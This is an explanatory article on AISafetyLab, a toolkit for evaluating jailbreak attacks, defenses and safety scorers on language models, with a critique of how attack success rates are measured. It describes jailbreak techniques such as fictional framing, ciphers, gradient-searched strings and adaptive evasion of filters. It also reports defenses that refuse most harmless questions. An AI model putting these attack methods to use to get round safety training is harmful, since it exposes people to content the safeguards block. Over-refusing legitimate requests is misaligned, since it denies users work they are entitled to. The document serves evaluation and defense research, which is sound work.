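# AISafetyLab: Tsinghua's toolkit of jailbreak attacks, defenses and safety scorers

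## What AISafetyLab is and why it was built

AISafetyLab is an open-source Python toolkit for testing and improving the safety of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It includes 13 methods for attacking these models, 16 defenses and seven ways of judging whether an answer is unsafe. Methods of each kind share a programming interface, so a researcher can apply a defense to a model, attack it and score the answers without writing new code for each step. The Conversational AI (CoAI) group at Tsinghua University in Beijing made the toolkit with colleagues at Beihang University.

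The group, which publishes its software under the name thu-coai, released the code on 31 December 2024, according to the project's front page, thu-coai's *AISafetyLab* (2024). The 13-page paper, Zhang, Lei and colleagues' *AISafetyLab* (2025), followed on 24 February 2025. It describes the toolkit's design and compares the attacks and defenses on Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023. Of its 16 authors, Zhexin Zhang, Leqi Lei, Junxiao Yang and Xijie Huang are equal first authors, and Minlie Huang is the corresponding author.

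Despite the broad "AI" in the name, the paper covers only language models. The front page lists future work on safety methods for multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) and for agents (which carry out tasks with software tools).

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make such a model give an answer it would normally refuse. The model under attack is called the target model. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play. Others encode it in a cipher or translate it into a language that was rare in the safety training. Still others come from an automated search for wording that works.

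Researchers debate why this works. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, traced it to a conflict between two goals. A chat model learns to be helpful and safe, but ordinary training never makes explicit which goal comes first. This hardly matters for a blunt harmful question, because the model has learned to refuse many like it. A disguised question looks unlike the training examples, so the model can put helpfulness first. They combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, and ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 66.4% of the resulting 1,000 inputs. Adding an instruction that ranked safety above helpfulness cut the figure to 3.6%, while a reminder to be safe, without the ranking, reduced it to 28.1%. That gap is decent evidence for the hypothesis, though the ranking instruction also came with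 two worked examples, which may account for part of it.

Percentages like these are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the target model's answer counts as unsafe:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of answers labeled unsafe}}{\text{number of harmful requests}} \times 100\%$$

If a model gives unsafe answers to 23 of 50 harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. With so few requests, a single answer changes the rate by two percentage points.

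A scorer (other papers call it a judge or an evaluator) is the rule or model that labels an answer safe or unsafe. The crudest scorers look for stock phrases of refusal and count any answer without one as a success for the attack. Better ones are language models, either trained for the job or given instructions on what to look for. Scorers differ widely in accuracy and speed. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them against 400 hand-labeled answers. Phrase matching took one second and got 66.75% of the labels right, but it flagged 40% of the harmless answers as harmful. GPT-4-turbo got 93.5% right and took 12 minutes. A small trained classifier got 90.5% right in 15 seconds.

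Even human labels are not fully reliable, because people disagree about what "unsafe" means. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 answers that GPT-4 and human annotators had labeled differently, and judged 42% of them to be truly controversial. In a typical case, the question contains a biased opinion and the answer changes the subject without correcting it. That answer is unsafe by a strict standard but safe by a loose one.

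An ASR also means little without knowing how much access the attacker had to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. A gray-box attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A black-box attacker sees only the text of the answers, as an ordinary user does. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model whose weights are free to download. The maker of a closed commercial model has more reason to worry about black-box attacks, but an input tuned on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too.

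A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model or defense refuses. They usually test this with questions that only sound dangerous. Lowering the ASR can sharply raise over-refusal. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to forget harmful answers. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, fell from 85% to 3%, but refusals on 250 harmless questions from the XSTest test set rose from 4% to 29.6%.

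### Why published numbers could not be compared

By 2024, researchers had published many jailbreak attacks and a growing number of defenses, nearly all with impressive results in their own papers. Zhang and colleagues built AISafetyLab because those results could not be used to rank the methods, since each paper used a different model, list of questions and scorer. Anyone who wanted a fair comparison first had to rebuild the earlier methods, which took a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues had made the same complaint a year earlier, adding that many methods came without source code and that rebuilding them was error-prone.

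The best early measurement of the problem is in *HarmBench* (2024), where Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks, with little overlap in the methods each paper compared. They also found that the maximum length of the target model's answer, which most papers had not specified, could shift the ASR by up to 30% under phrase-matching scorers. This is probably because a longer answer has more room for a refusal phrase.

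Length is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Other differences run deeper, and the fullest account of them came a year after AISafetyLab, from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One of their cases concerns the number of tries. An earlier paper had reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, a well-known white-box attack that uses the model's internal gradients to search for an effective string of characters. But the new method drew 392 answers for every request and put forward the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of drawing an unsafe answer on any one try. Over 392 tries the chance of at least one such answer is

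$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

so a nearly harmless model would look almost defenseless. Chouldechova and colleagues then asked Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful questions, with no jailbreak at all, and drew 50 answers to each with the randomness turned up high. At least one answer was unsafe for 83% of the questions. Most of the jailbreaks in a large published comparison had scored below 60% on that model.

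The test questions can also be flawed. That same comparison used 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it wouldn't clearly violate any policy. Vicuna-7B answered 52% of the 160 without any attack, which may be due more to the choice of requests than to a weakness in the model.

Then there is the scorer's error. Call the true share of unsafe answers $\alpha$. Let TPR be the share of unsafe answers that the scorer catches and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the ASR that comes out is

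$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Two equally unsafe models can get different measured ASRs even when the scorer is equally accurate on both. For example, two models might both give unsafe answers half the time, and a scorer might be right on 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured ASR is 60%. If the corresponding rates for the second model are 76% and 16%, the measured ASR is 46%, which is 14 points lower. The same can happen between two attacks on one model, for instance when one attack tends to produce garbled answers that the scorer mistakes for harmful ones.

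A shared toolkit addresses some of this directly. Running every attack against the same model, on the same requests, with the same answer length and scorer removes four large sources of noise. A toolkit helps much less with the number of tries each method gets, poor questions, or a scorer that errs more on one attack's output than on another's, because those depend on how people set up the experiment.

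### EasyJailbreak and HarmBench

The AISafetyLab paper compares the toolkit with two predecessors, both from early 2024. EasyJailbreak came from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that March. Zhou and colleagues found that they could rebuild existing attacks from four kinds of component: a selector picks the most promising inputs, a mutator rewrites them, a constraint discards those bound to fail, and an evaluator checks whether the target model gave in. Someone with an idea for an attack could write one new component and reuse the rest. They ran 11 attacks on ten models, with an average attack success rate of 63%. The rate was 57% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 33% for GPT-4. All of these models are now old, so the figures matter mainly as a record of what a common test bench made possible.

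AISafetyLab clearly draws on EasyJailbreak. Its front page acknowledges the project by name, and 11 of its 13 attacks also appear in the EasyJailbreak paper's table of methods. The other two, AdvPrompter and LAA, are gray-box attacks from 2024. On the attack side, AISafetyLab mostly consolidated existing work. But EasyJailbreak had no defense module, so users could learn how easily an undefended model broke but not what would protect it.

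HarmBench, released in February 2024, is a toolkit and a set of questions, and the questions have probably been used more widely than the toolkit. A team from the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions wrote 510 descriptions of harmful behavior, 400 in text only and 110 with images. Of the text-only ones, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 include a passage of context that makes the request more specific. The team tried to leave out anything that many people might ask for good reasons. It set aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for the final test, and barred tuning attacks or defenses on the test items. In their forgetting experiment, Zhang and colleagues used half of the 200 plain requests for training and the other half to test whether the effect carried over to questions the model had not been trained on.

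For scoring, Mazeika and colleagues trained their own classifier from Llama 2 13B, which AISafetyLab includes as one of its seven scorers. They fixed the answer length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also counted a clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack even if the result would not work, so that a model would not be rated safe merely because it was incompetent. They ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Within a family of models, size made no difference to robustness.

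HarmBench standardized the questions and the scoring, but not the settings that most attacks have. This matters for any toolkit of attacks, because different settings of one attack can give quite different results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that HarmBench has no rule for choosing among them, so a single attack success rate (ASR) for an attack is incomplete.

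HarmBench did cover defenses, but Mazeika and colleagues focused their experiments on safeguards built into the model rather than those added around it, such as input and output filters. They introduced their own defense, R2D2, a training method that keeps attacking the model while it learns. GCG had an ASR of 5.9% against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, but R2D2 helped less against attacks that work very differently from GCG.

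AISafetyLab fills this gap with 16 defenses. Three are training-time defenses, which change the model's weights through further training. The other 13 are inference-time defenses, which apply before, during or after the model writes its answer, and many of these are of the kind that HarmBench left aside. On this basis, Zhang and colleagues claim that AISafetyLab is the first toolkit to integrate various defenses. The claim is clearly right when compared with EasyJailbreak. Compared with HarmBench, it depends on the word "various", since HarmBench included a defense of its own and tested models with safety training, but offering 16 interchangeable defenses is different from offering one.

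### The group behind it

CoAI worked on conversation before it turned to safety. The university page of CoAI's Minlie Huang, *Research Interests*, gives the most prominence to older work such as the Emotional Chatting Machine, an early attempt to build emotion into neural dialogue systems. From 2023 the group published a series of papers on language model safety, and the toolkit includes three of its own methods. ShieldLM is a scorer that explains its verdicts and follows rules set by the user. It was trained on thousands of labeled answers in Chinese and English. Goal Prioritization instructs a model to put safety before helpfulness, and Safe Unlearning trains a model to forget harmful answers.

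Zhexin Zhang is the first author of all three papers and of the AISafetyLab paper, so the group knew from its own experiments how much work a fair comparison took. Two of the defenses it went on to compare were its own.

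## How it runs attacks, defenses and scoring

AISafetyLab has three core modules that make methods from different papers interchangeable, so that users can compare them. A request passes through the modules in turn. The attack module rewords a harmful request to get it past the target model's safety training. The defense module is meant to keep an unsafe answer from reaching the user, and the evaluation module labels the final output as safe or unsafe.

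### Attacks

Zhang and colleagues break an attack into four steps. Initialization loads the target model and the harmful requests. Mutation rewords a request, and selection ranks the new versions and keeps the most promising. Feedback measures how close an attempt came to success and guides the next round of mutation.

Many attacks differ at only one or two of these steps, so they can share code for the rest. For example, PAIR and TAP both have a language model rewrite the request repeatedly, but TAP also generates several variants each round and discards the weak ones. Some attacks need only part of the cycle, such as one that only translates requests and has little use for feedback. The design closely resembles EasyJailbreak's, as expected given their shared history.

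Of the 13 attacks, only GCG is white-box. AutoDAN, LAA and AdvPrompter are gray-box, and the other nine are black-box. The line between white-box and gray-box is not sharp, since Zhang and colleagues list AutoDAN and AdvPrompter as white-box in their review of earlier work.

It is more informative to group the attacks by how they arrive at their wording:

- **Gradient search.** GCG works this way. Gradients measure how small changes in the input would alter the model's output.
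- **Evolutionary and random search.** AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer vary a pool of prompts and keep the ones that work best, while LAA combines a template with random changes.
- **Rewriting by another model.** PAIR, TAP and ReNeLLM give this job to a language model, and AdvPrompter trains one specially for it.
- **Fictional framing.** DeepInception places the request inside nested layers of fiction.
- **Encoding or translation.** Cipher encodes the request, and MultiLingual translates it into less common languages.

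The remaining two attacks are the In-Context Learning Attack (ICA), which puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the actual request, and Jailbroken, a set of techniques aimed at known weaknesses in safety training.

Every attack has the same two entry points. One runs the attack on a whole set of requests and saves the results, and the other rewrites a single request. The scoring script reads the saved results, so a slow attack only has to run once.

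### Defenses that work while the model is in use

The 13 inference-time defenses act at three stages.

| Stage | Receives | Returns | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocess | The user's request | The request, possibly reworded, or a rejection | PPL, Prompt Guard, Self Reminder, Goal Prioritization, ICD, Paraphrase |
| Intraprocess | The request as it leaves the first stage | An answer | SmoothLLM, Erase and Check, RA-LLM, SafeDecoding, DRO |
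| Postprocess | The answer | The answer, possibly corrected or replaced | Self Evaluation, Aligner |

Two of the preprocess defenses are filters. PPL is short for perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $W$ of $n$ tokens, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

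where $\Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if every token has a probability of 1/5,000, it is 5,000. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and the character strings that GCG finds usually have very high perplexity, so a filter with a suitable threshold stops them. A fluent role-play passes easily. Prompt Guard, the other filter, is a classifier from Meta that recognizes attack prompts. It is tiny: the version that Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested has 86 million parameters, about an eightieth of Vicuna-7B's size.

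The other four preprocess defenses let the request through but change what the model reads. Self Reminder surrounds the request with instructions to answer responsibly. Goal Prioritization adds an instruction to put safety before helpfulness. ICD (in-context defense) does the reverse of ICA by adding examples of a model refusing harmful requests. Paraphrase has a language model reword the request, which should disable any attack string that works only in its exact form.

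Three of the intraprocess defenses exploit the same brittleness by testing altered copies of the request. SmoothLLM makes several copies with random changes to the characters, gets an answer to each and returns one that agrees with the majority. RA-LLM (Robustly Aligned LLM) deletes random parts of the request and checks whether the model still answers. If the model refuses too many of the shortened versions, RA-LLM treats the request as an attack.

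Erase and Check is more systematic and comes with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defense deletes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version, so after 20 deletions the filter checks the original request. If the filter flags that request as harmful, the defense catches the attack, whatever the 20 tokens were. The guarantee covers only additions up to the length the defense is set to delete, and it depends on the filter's accuracy. The defense also requires many checks per request, and far more if the added tokens could be anywhere in the text.

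The SafeDecoding and DRO defenses act inside the model. A language model chooses each token according to a set of probabilities, and SafeDecoding shifts those probabilities toward refusals and safety warnings. DRO works on the model's hidden representations, the internal numbers that encode what it has read, to separate harmful requests more clearly from harmless ones.

Other toolkits assign defenses to different stages. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Erase and Check as input defenses, and Self Reminder, Goal Prioritization and ICD as methods that act inside the model. AISafetyLab's placement probably reflects how the code runs, since SmoothLLM and RA-LLM have to query the target model. Because the groupings differ, findings about "preprocess defenses" from two toolkits may concern quite different methods.

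After the model answers, Self Evaluation uses a language model to check whether the answer is harmful. Aligner uses a small separate model trained to improve poor answers, so it can correct a partly acceptable answer that a filter would discard.

### Stacking defenses

To combine inference-time defenses, a user passes them to the toolkit as a list. The preprocess defenses run first. If any of them rejects the request, the user gets a fixed apology, and neither the target model nor the later defenses run. Otherwise the request goes to the intraprocess defense, or straight to the model if there is none. Zhang and colleagues describe using only one defense at this stage, which makes sense because defenses such as SmoothLLM and SafeDecoding each take over generating the answer. The postprocess defenses then review the result.

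When any filter can reject a request, adding filters can increase the number of harmless requests rejected. If two filters each wrongly reject 5% of harmless requests, together they reject 5% if they make all the same mistakes and 10% if they share none. Luo and Han measured this effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Prompt Guard and a second filter, WildGuard, together cut the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 90.4% and wrongly rejected 1.2% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Using four filters, two before the model and two after it, was a poor tradeoff, at least on this model, because it cut the ASR only slightly more, by 92.3%, but wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless prompts.

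For defenses that reword the request, the order matters too. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, Luo and Han found that ICD followed by Self Reminder lowered the ASR by an average of 30.5%, against 21.9% with the order reversed. That order also did more damage to ordinary answers, lowering a standard measure of their quality by 13.9%, compared with 9.7%. AISafetyLab makes such experiments easy to set up, but a user can't assume that the benefits of two good defenses will add together.

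### Defenses that retrain the model

Safety-Tuning, one of the three training-time defenses, adds examples of safe answers to the data used to train a model to follow instructions. A small share of these examples improves safety considerably, but too many make the model overcautious.

Safe RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In Safe RLHF, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm, so training can reward helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. In ordinary RLHF, people give one overall preference and have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

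Safe Unlearning mainly uses examples of harmful answers, which it trains the model to forget. The hope is that this will also reduce the model's ability to give related answers, including in response to jailbreaks that were not used in training.

A researcher can attack the retrained model like any other, with or without inference-time defenses around it.

### Scoring the answers

Each of the seven scorers takes a request and an answer and returns 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the average score. Because all the scorers are called the same way, a researcher can rescore a set of saved answers with a different one and see how much the result depends on the scorer.

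The two rule-based scorers check only wording. PatternScorer labels an answer unsafe if it contains no known refusal phrase, while PrefixMatchScorer labels it unsafe if it begins with the opening that the attack was meant to elicit. An answer that matches nothing, such as gibberish, therefore counts as unsafe under the first rule but safe under the second. This can change results greatly. With rules of these two types, Chen and colleagues got ASRs of 93% and 0% for GCG on Vicuna-7B.

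Four scorers use models trained for the job, which judge the content of the answer:

- **ClassificationScorer** loads a small classifier from the GPTFuzzer project by default, and users can substitute their own.
- **ShieldLMScorer** and **HarmBenchScorer** run the group's own ShieldLM and the HarmBench classifier.
- **LlamaGuard3Scorer** uses Meta's Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety model, and names the category of harm when it finds an answer unsafe.

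PromptedLLMScorer has a general chat model judge safety using written instructions, with a choice of four sets from earlier papers. This is the most flexible type of scorer because users can change the standard by editing text instead of training a model, but the verdict depends on both the instructions and the chat model.

A separate OverRefusalScorer uses a language model to judge whether an answer to a harmless question is a refusal. It takes the same inputs as the other scorers, so testing a defense on both harmful and harmless requests requires almost no extra code.

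### One request from start to finish

Suppose an attack has hidden a request for a blackmail letter inside a role-play, and the researcher has chosen Self Reminder and Aligner as defenses. Self Reminder puts an instruction to be responsible and avoid harmful content before the role-play, and repeats the point after it. It never rejects anything, so the longer text goes to the target model. With no intraprocess defense, the model answers normally.

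Vicuna-7B may well write the letter. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) found that self-reminders cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT but only from 87% to 70% on Vicuna. They explain that a reminder helps only if the model has already learned the values it refers to, and Vicuna's training did not emphasize those values.

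If Aligner works as intended, it replaces the letter with a refusal or harmless advice. Llama Guard 3 then scores the plain request together with Aligner's text and returns 0. If Aligner had left the letter intact, Llama Guard 3 should have returned 1 and a category of harm.

That 0 is a score for the whole chain. The attack did work on Vicuna-7B, but the researcher would have to score the model's answer without Aligner to find that out. If Prompt Guard had been in the stack and had rejected the role-play, the scorer would have received only the fixed apology, and the result would have contained no information about the model.

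### Supporting modules, new methods and supported models

Four smaller modules support the core ones. The models module gives every model the same chat functions, for single requests or batches, and retries when an online service returns an error. The dataset module loads requests from local files or from Hugging Face, a public host of models and data. It can also load part of a set, which helps in resuming an interrupted experiment. The utils module holds shared helper functions, including the perplexity calculation, and the logging module keeps a time-stamped record of each run.

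To add an attack, a developer writes a class that extends BaseAttackManager and fills in the two entry points, reusing existing mutation and selection code where it fits. A new scorer extends BaseScorer and needs a score function that returns 0 or 1. For an inference-time defense, the developer decides which of the three stages it belongs to, then writes a settings file and the code that checks or changes the text at that stage. A training-time defense takes more work because it needs its own data preparation and training code.

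The toolkit accepts local models compatible with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running open models, and online models with an interface compatible with OpenAI's. GCG needs gradients, DRO needs hidden representations and the training-time defenses need the weights, so these methods require a local model. Methods that handle only text, such as PAIR and Self Reminder, can work with either kind.

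## What the comparison on Vicuna-7B found, and how far it can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues used the toolkit to run all 13 attacks against all 16 defenses on one model, Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They chose it because its safety is weak, so most attacks work on it and there are successful attacks for the defenses to prevent. Every pairing used the same 50 requests from HarmBench, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. Each of the three training-time defenses used about 1,000 training samples.

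AISafetyLab measured over-refusal with the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. A typical question is how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to answer.

Some of Vicuna-7B's weaknesses have largely gone from later models. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 58% for GCG on Vicuna-7B, but only 4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3% on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. GCG still reached 45% on DeepSeek-R1. A defense that stops GCG on Vicuna-7B may be solving a problem that many newer models don't have.

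### The main results

With no defense, the 13 attacks had an average ASR of 61.2%. The table shows how much six of the defenses lowered it and how many harmless questions the model refused with each one.

| Defense | Average ASR | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 5.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| RA-LLM | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Self Evaluation | 12.9% | 29.2% |
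| Safe Unlearning | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Erase and Check | 23.1% | 99.6% |

Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier for detecting attack prompts, stopped every attack without increasing refusals of harmless questions. RA-LLM and Erase-and-Check also cut the attack success rate substantially, but they refused more than nine in ten harmless questions.

Erase and Check rejects a request if any shortened version looks harmful, which probably explains much of its 99.6% refusal rate. The question about the Python process, for example, becomes a question about how to kill something once its last two words are removed. Errors also add up over many checks. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts would reject about 40% of harmless requests after ten independent checks. Nearly a quarter of the attacks still got through, perhaps because the defense deletes only a limited number of words and many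 attack prompts are long.

Tests that leave out over-refusal can make such a defense look excellent. Chen and colleagues rate RA-LLM and ICD best in their own experiments on Vicuna-7B, but their defense tables contain only attack success rates. RA-LLM's 93.2% in AISafetyLab may be partly due to its settings, since the user decides how many refusals of shortened requests count as a sign of attack.

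Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning worked best among the training-time defenses. Each method got about 1,000 samples, which is fair in one sense but may favor methods that need little data. Safe RLHF, for example, has to learn people's preferences about both helpfulness and harm, and its developers trained it on far more samples.

GCG's attack success rate fell from 82% with no defense to an average of 18.4% across the defenses, while AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, still averaged 56.4%. The difference makes sense because many of the defenses detect odd character strings or alter the exact wording of a request.

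### Where the written analysis and the table disagree

Zhang and colleagues name three inference-time defenses as the best and leave out Goal Prioritization, although its average ASR is lower than that of two of the three. The omission is odd because Goal Prioritization is the group's own method. If over-refusal counts too, Goal Prioritization arguably ranks second in the table above, behind Prompt Guard.

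They also write that the perplexity filter, PPL, stops only unreadable prompts. Yet in their table it cuts the ASR of ReNeLLM, whose prompts are readable, to 2%. Readable text can still have high perplexity. ReNeLLM often puts the request inside an unusual task, such as completing a piece of code, and the odd format may push the perplexity over the filter's threshold. The result depends heavily on where that threshold is set. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same model, ReNeLLM's ASR was still 34% with a perplexity filter, compared with 47% with no defense.

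Two names in the table can also confuse readers. "SAA" is the attack that the text calls LAA (the paper that introduced it describes "simple adaptive attacks"), and "Robust Aligned" is RA-LLM.

### What 50 requests can show

The usual 95% margin of error for a measured rate $p$ on $n$ requests is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate near 50% measured on 50 requests, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Two attacks that score 50% and 60% against the same defense could easily rank in the opposite order on a different 50 requests.

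Averages over 13 attacks are steadier because each is based on 650 answers. Goal Prioritization's 10.2% corresponds to about 66 unsafe answers, RA-LLM's 11.8% to 77 and Self Evaluation's 12.9% to 84. If all 650 answers were independent, the margin of error on Goal Prioritization's figure would be about 2.3 points. The real margin is wider because every attack uses the same 50 requests, so the order of these three by ASR is uncertain. The gaps in over-refusal are much more reliable. Self Evaluation refused 73 of the 250 harmless questions and Goal Prioritization refused 44, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

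In some cells of the table, the attack succeeded more often with a defense than without one. PAIR's ASR rose from 64% with no defense to 82% under SmoothLLM, or from 32 unsafe answers to 41. This could be chance, since a few large swings are likely among 208 pairings of attack and defense. SmoothLLM could also have caused the rise, because its majority vote over altered copies of the request amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If each of nine copies independently had a 64% chance of drawing an unsafe answer, the majority would be unsafe 81% of the time. The real effect should be smaller because requests differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues got the opposite result, with PAIR's ASR at 74% on undefended Vicuna-7B and 37% under SmoothLLM, so it would be unwise to conclude that SmoothLLM helps this attack in general.

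A score of zero also has a margin of error, although the formula above gives none. If a defense lets through a share $p$ of attacks, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer in 50 tries is $(1-p)^{50}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. So 0 of 50 against a given attack is compatible with a true rate near 6%. At that rate, nearly 60,000 of a million attempted jailbreaks would succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives formulas for what such tests can establish about rare failures in general and compares current practice with them.

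Prompt Guard scored zero against all 13 attacks, which is stronger evidence than a single zero, but not 13 times stronger. Some attacks put nearly the same text around every request. If the filter recognizes that text, it will reject all 50 prompts, so those 50 results provide little more evidence than one would.

### A later test of Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard did not reduce the ASR to zero when Chen and colleagues tested it on Vicuna-7B, with 342 requests of their own and different scoring. Across the 12 attacks that their study shares with AISafetyLab, the average ASR in their tables is about 44% with no defense and 15% with Prompt Guard. The improvement was large but very uneven. Several attacks fell to 3% or less, including GCG at 2%, but AutoDAN still had an ASR of 30%, and another gray-box attack fell only from 72% to 69%.

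These figures are hard to reconcile with AISafetyLab's perfect score. The requests were different, and the threshold at which the filter rejects a prompt may have been too.

Training on similar prompts may also have helped Prompt Guard, since all 13 attacks were already public when Meta released it in July 2024. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this kind of overlap can raise a classifier's score. Fomin trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets with 105,000 examples, and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The AUC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time.

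Part of the reason is that datasets have recognizable styles. Fomin trained another classifier that identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office emails, a classifier can do well by learning what each looks like, without learning what makes a prompt malicious. Prompt Guard has the same risk, but the size of the gap may differ because it reads only text, whereas Fomin's classifiers read the model's internal activations.

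The over-refusal result for Prompt Guard needs similar caution. Its 5.2% matches the undefended model's rate, which suggests the filter rejected few or none of the 250 questions. But XSTest consists of short, direct questions containing alarming words, while Prompt Guard screens for the form of an attack. A fairer test of its false alarms would therefore include harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, such as long role-plays or instructions for a fictional character.

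### Fixed and adaptive attacks

None of the 13 attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defense it faced. But a real attacker who learns that a service rejects text with high perplexity can search for fluent wording instead, and one whose prompts a classifier keeps blocking can try variations until one passes.

GCG's average of 18.4% under defense shows that strings found without accounting for the defenses usually fail against them. Because the test was fixed, it leaves open how well GCG would do if the search also penalized strings that a given defense would catch. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They argued that fixed tests overstate how robust defenses are.

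The average ASR also matters less for security than the highest ASR in a defense's row, because an attacker will use whatever works best. An average of 10.2% over 13 attacks could mean that each succeeds about a tenth of the time, or that one always succeeds and the others almost never do. In the second case, the defense would be worthless against anyone who had found that attack.

A fixed test is still useful for ruling defenses out. If a defense fails against attacks that weren't designed to beat it, researchers don't need to build a stronger attack to reject it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defense works, particularly for a filter whose weights anyone can download and use to test attacks.

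### How far the scorer can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the responses counted as successes for DeepInception were harmless stories. Vicuna-7B often responded to the attack's fictional framing with a sinister story that contained nothing a criminal could use, but Llama Guard 3 still labeled it unsafe.

In an early version of the project's front page, Zhang and colleagues reported that the In-Context Learning Attack (ICA) had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but explained that this was a scoring error. They had put so many examples in the prompt that the input became too long and the model produced meaningless text, which the scorer counted as unsafe. In the paper, with no defense, ICA has the lowest ASR of the 13 attacks. This later figure is much more believable, and Chen and colleagues also found ICA the weakest of 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B, with an average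 ASR of 11%. But the error was caught only because the answers were obvious nonsense, and subtler scoring mistakes can go unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of scorer can matter. They applied 19 scorers to attacks on Vicuna-7B with no defense, and GCG's ASR ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the scorer. The table shows their results for three attacks under the scorers that AISafetyLab also includes, plus GPT-5 as an example of a general chat model used as a judge.

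| Scorer | GCG | DeepInception | LAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | 0% | 63% | 59% |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 10% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 81% | 84% |
| HarmBench classifier | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91% | 84% | 72% |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 93% | 70% | 33% |
| ShieldLM | 95% | 89% | 70% |

Even how the attacks rank depends on the scorer. Under Llama Guard 3, GCG is the strongest of the three and LAA the weakest. GPT-5 and the HarmBench classifier reverse that order. AISafetyLab's 82% for GCG on the undefended model is therefore probably due in part to its scorer, and the fall to 18.4% might have been much smaller with another scorer.

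In Chen and colleagues' figures, all 19 scorers put AutoDAN between 49% and 51%, even Google's ShieldGemma, which gave most other attacks less than 5%. Such a close match looks more like a quirk in the data than real agreement. But the scorers differ so widely on GCG that the general point doesn't depend on any one of them.

Researchers compare scorers with human labels to find out which is right, since disagreement between scorers doesn't show this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports such a test of older scorers. Three experts labeled the answers and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The first Llama Guard matched the experts on 72.0% of answers, and Llama Guard 2 on 87.7%. The HarmBench classifier matched them on 78.3% and wrongly flagged 26.8% of the safe answers.

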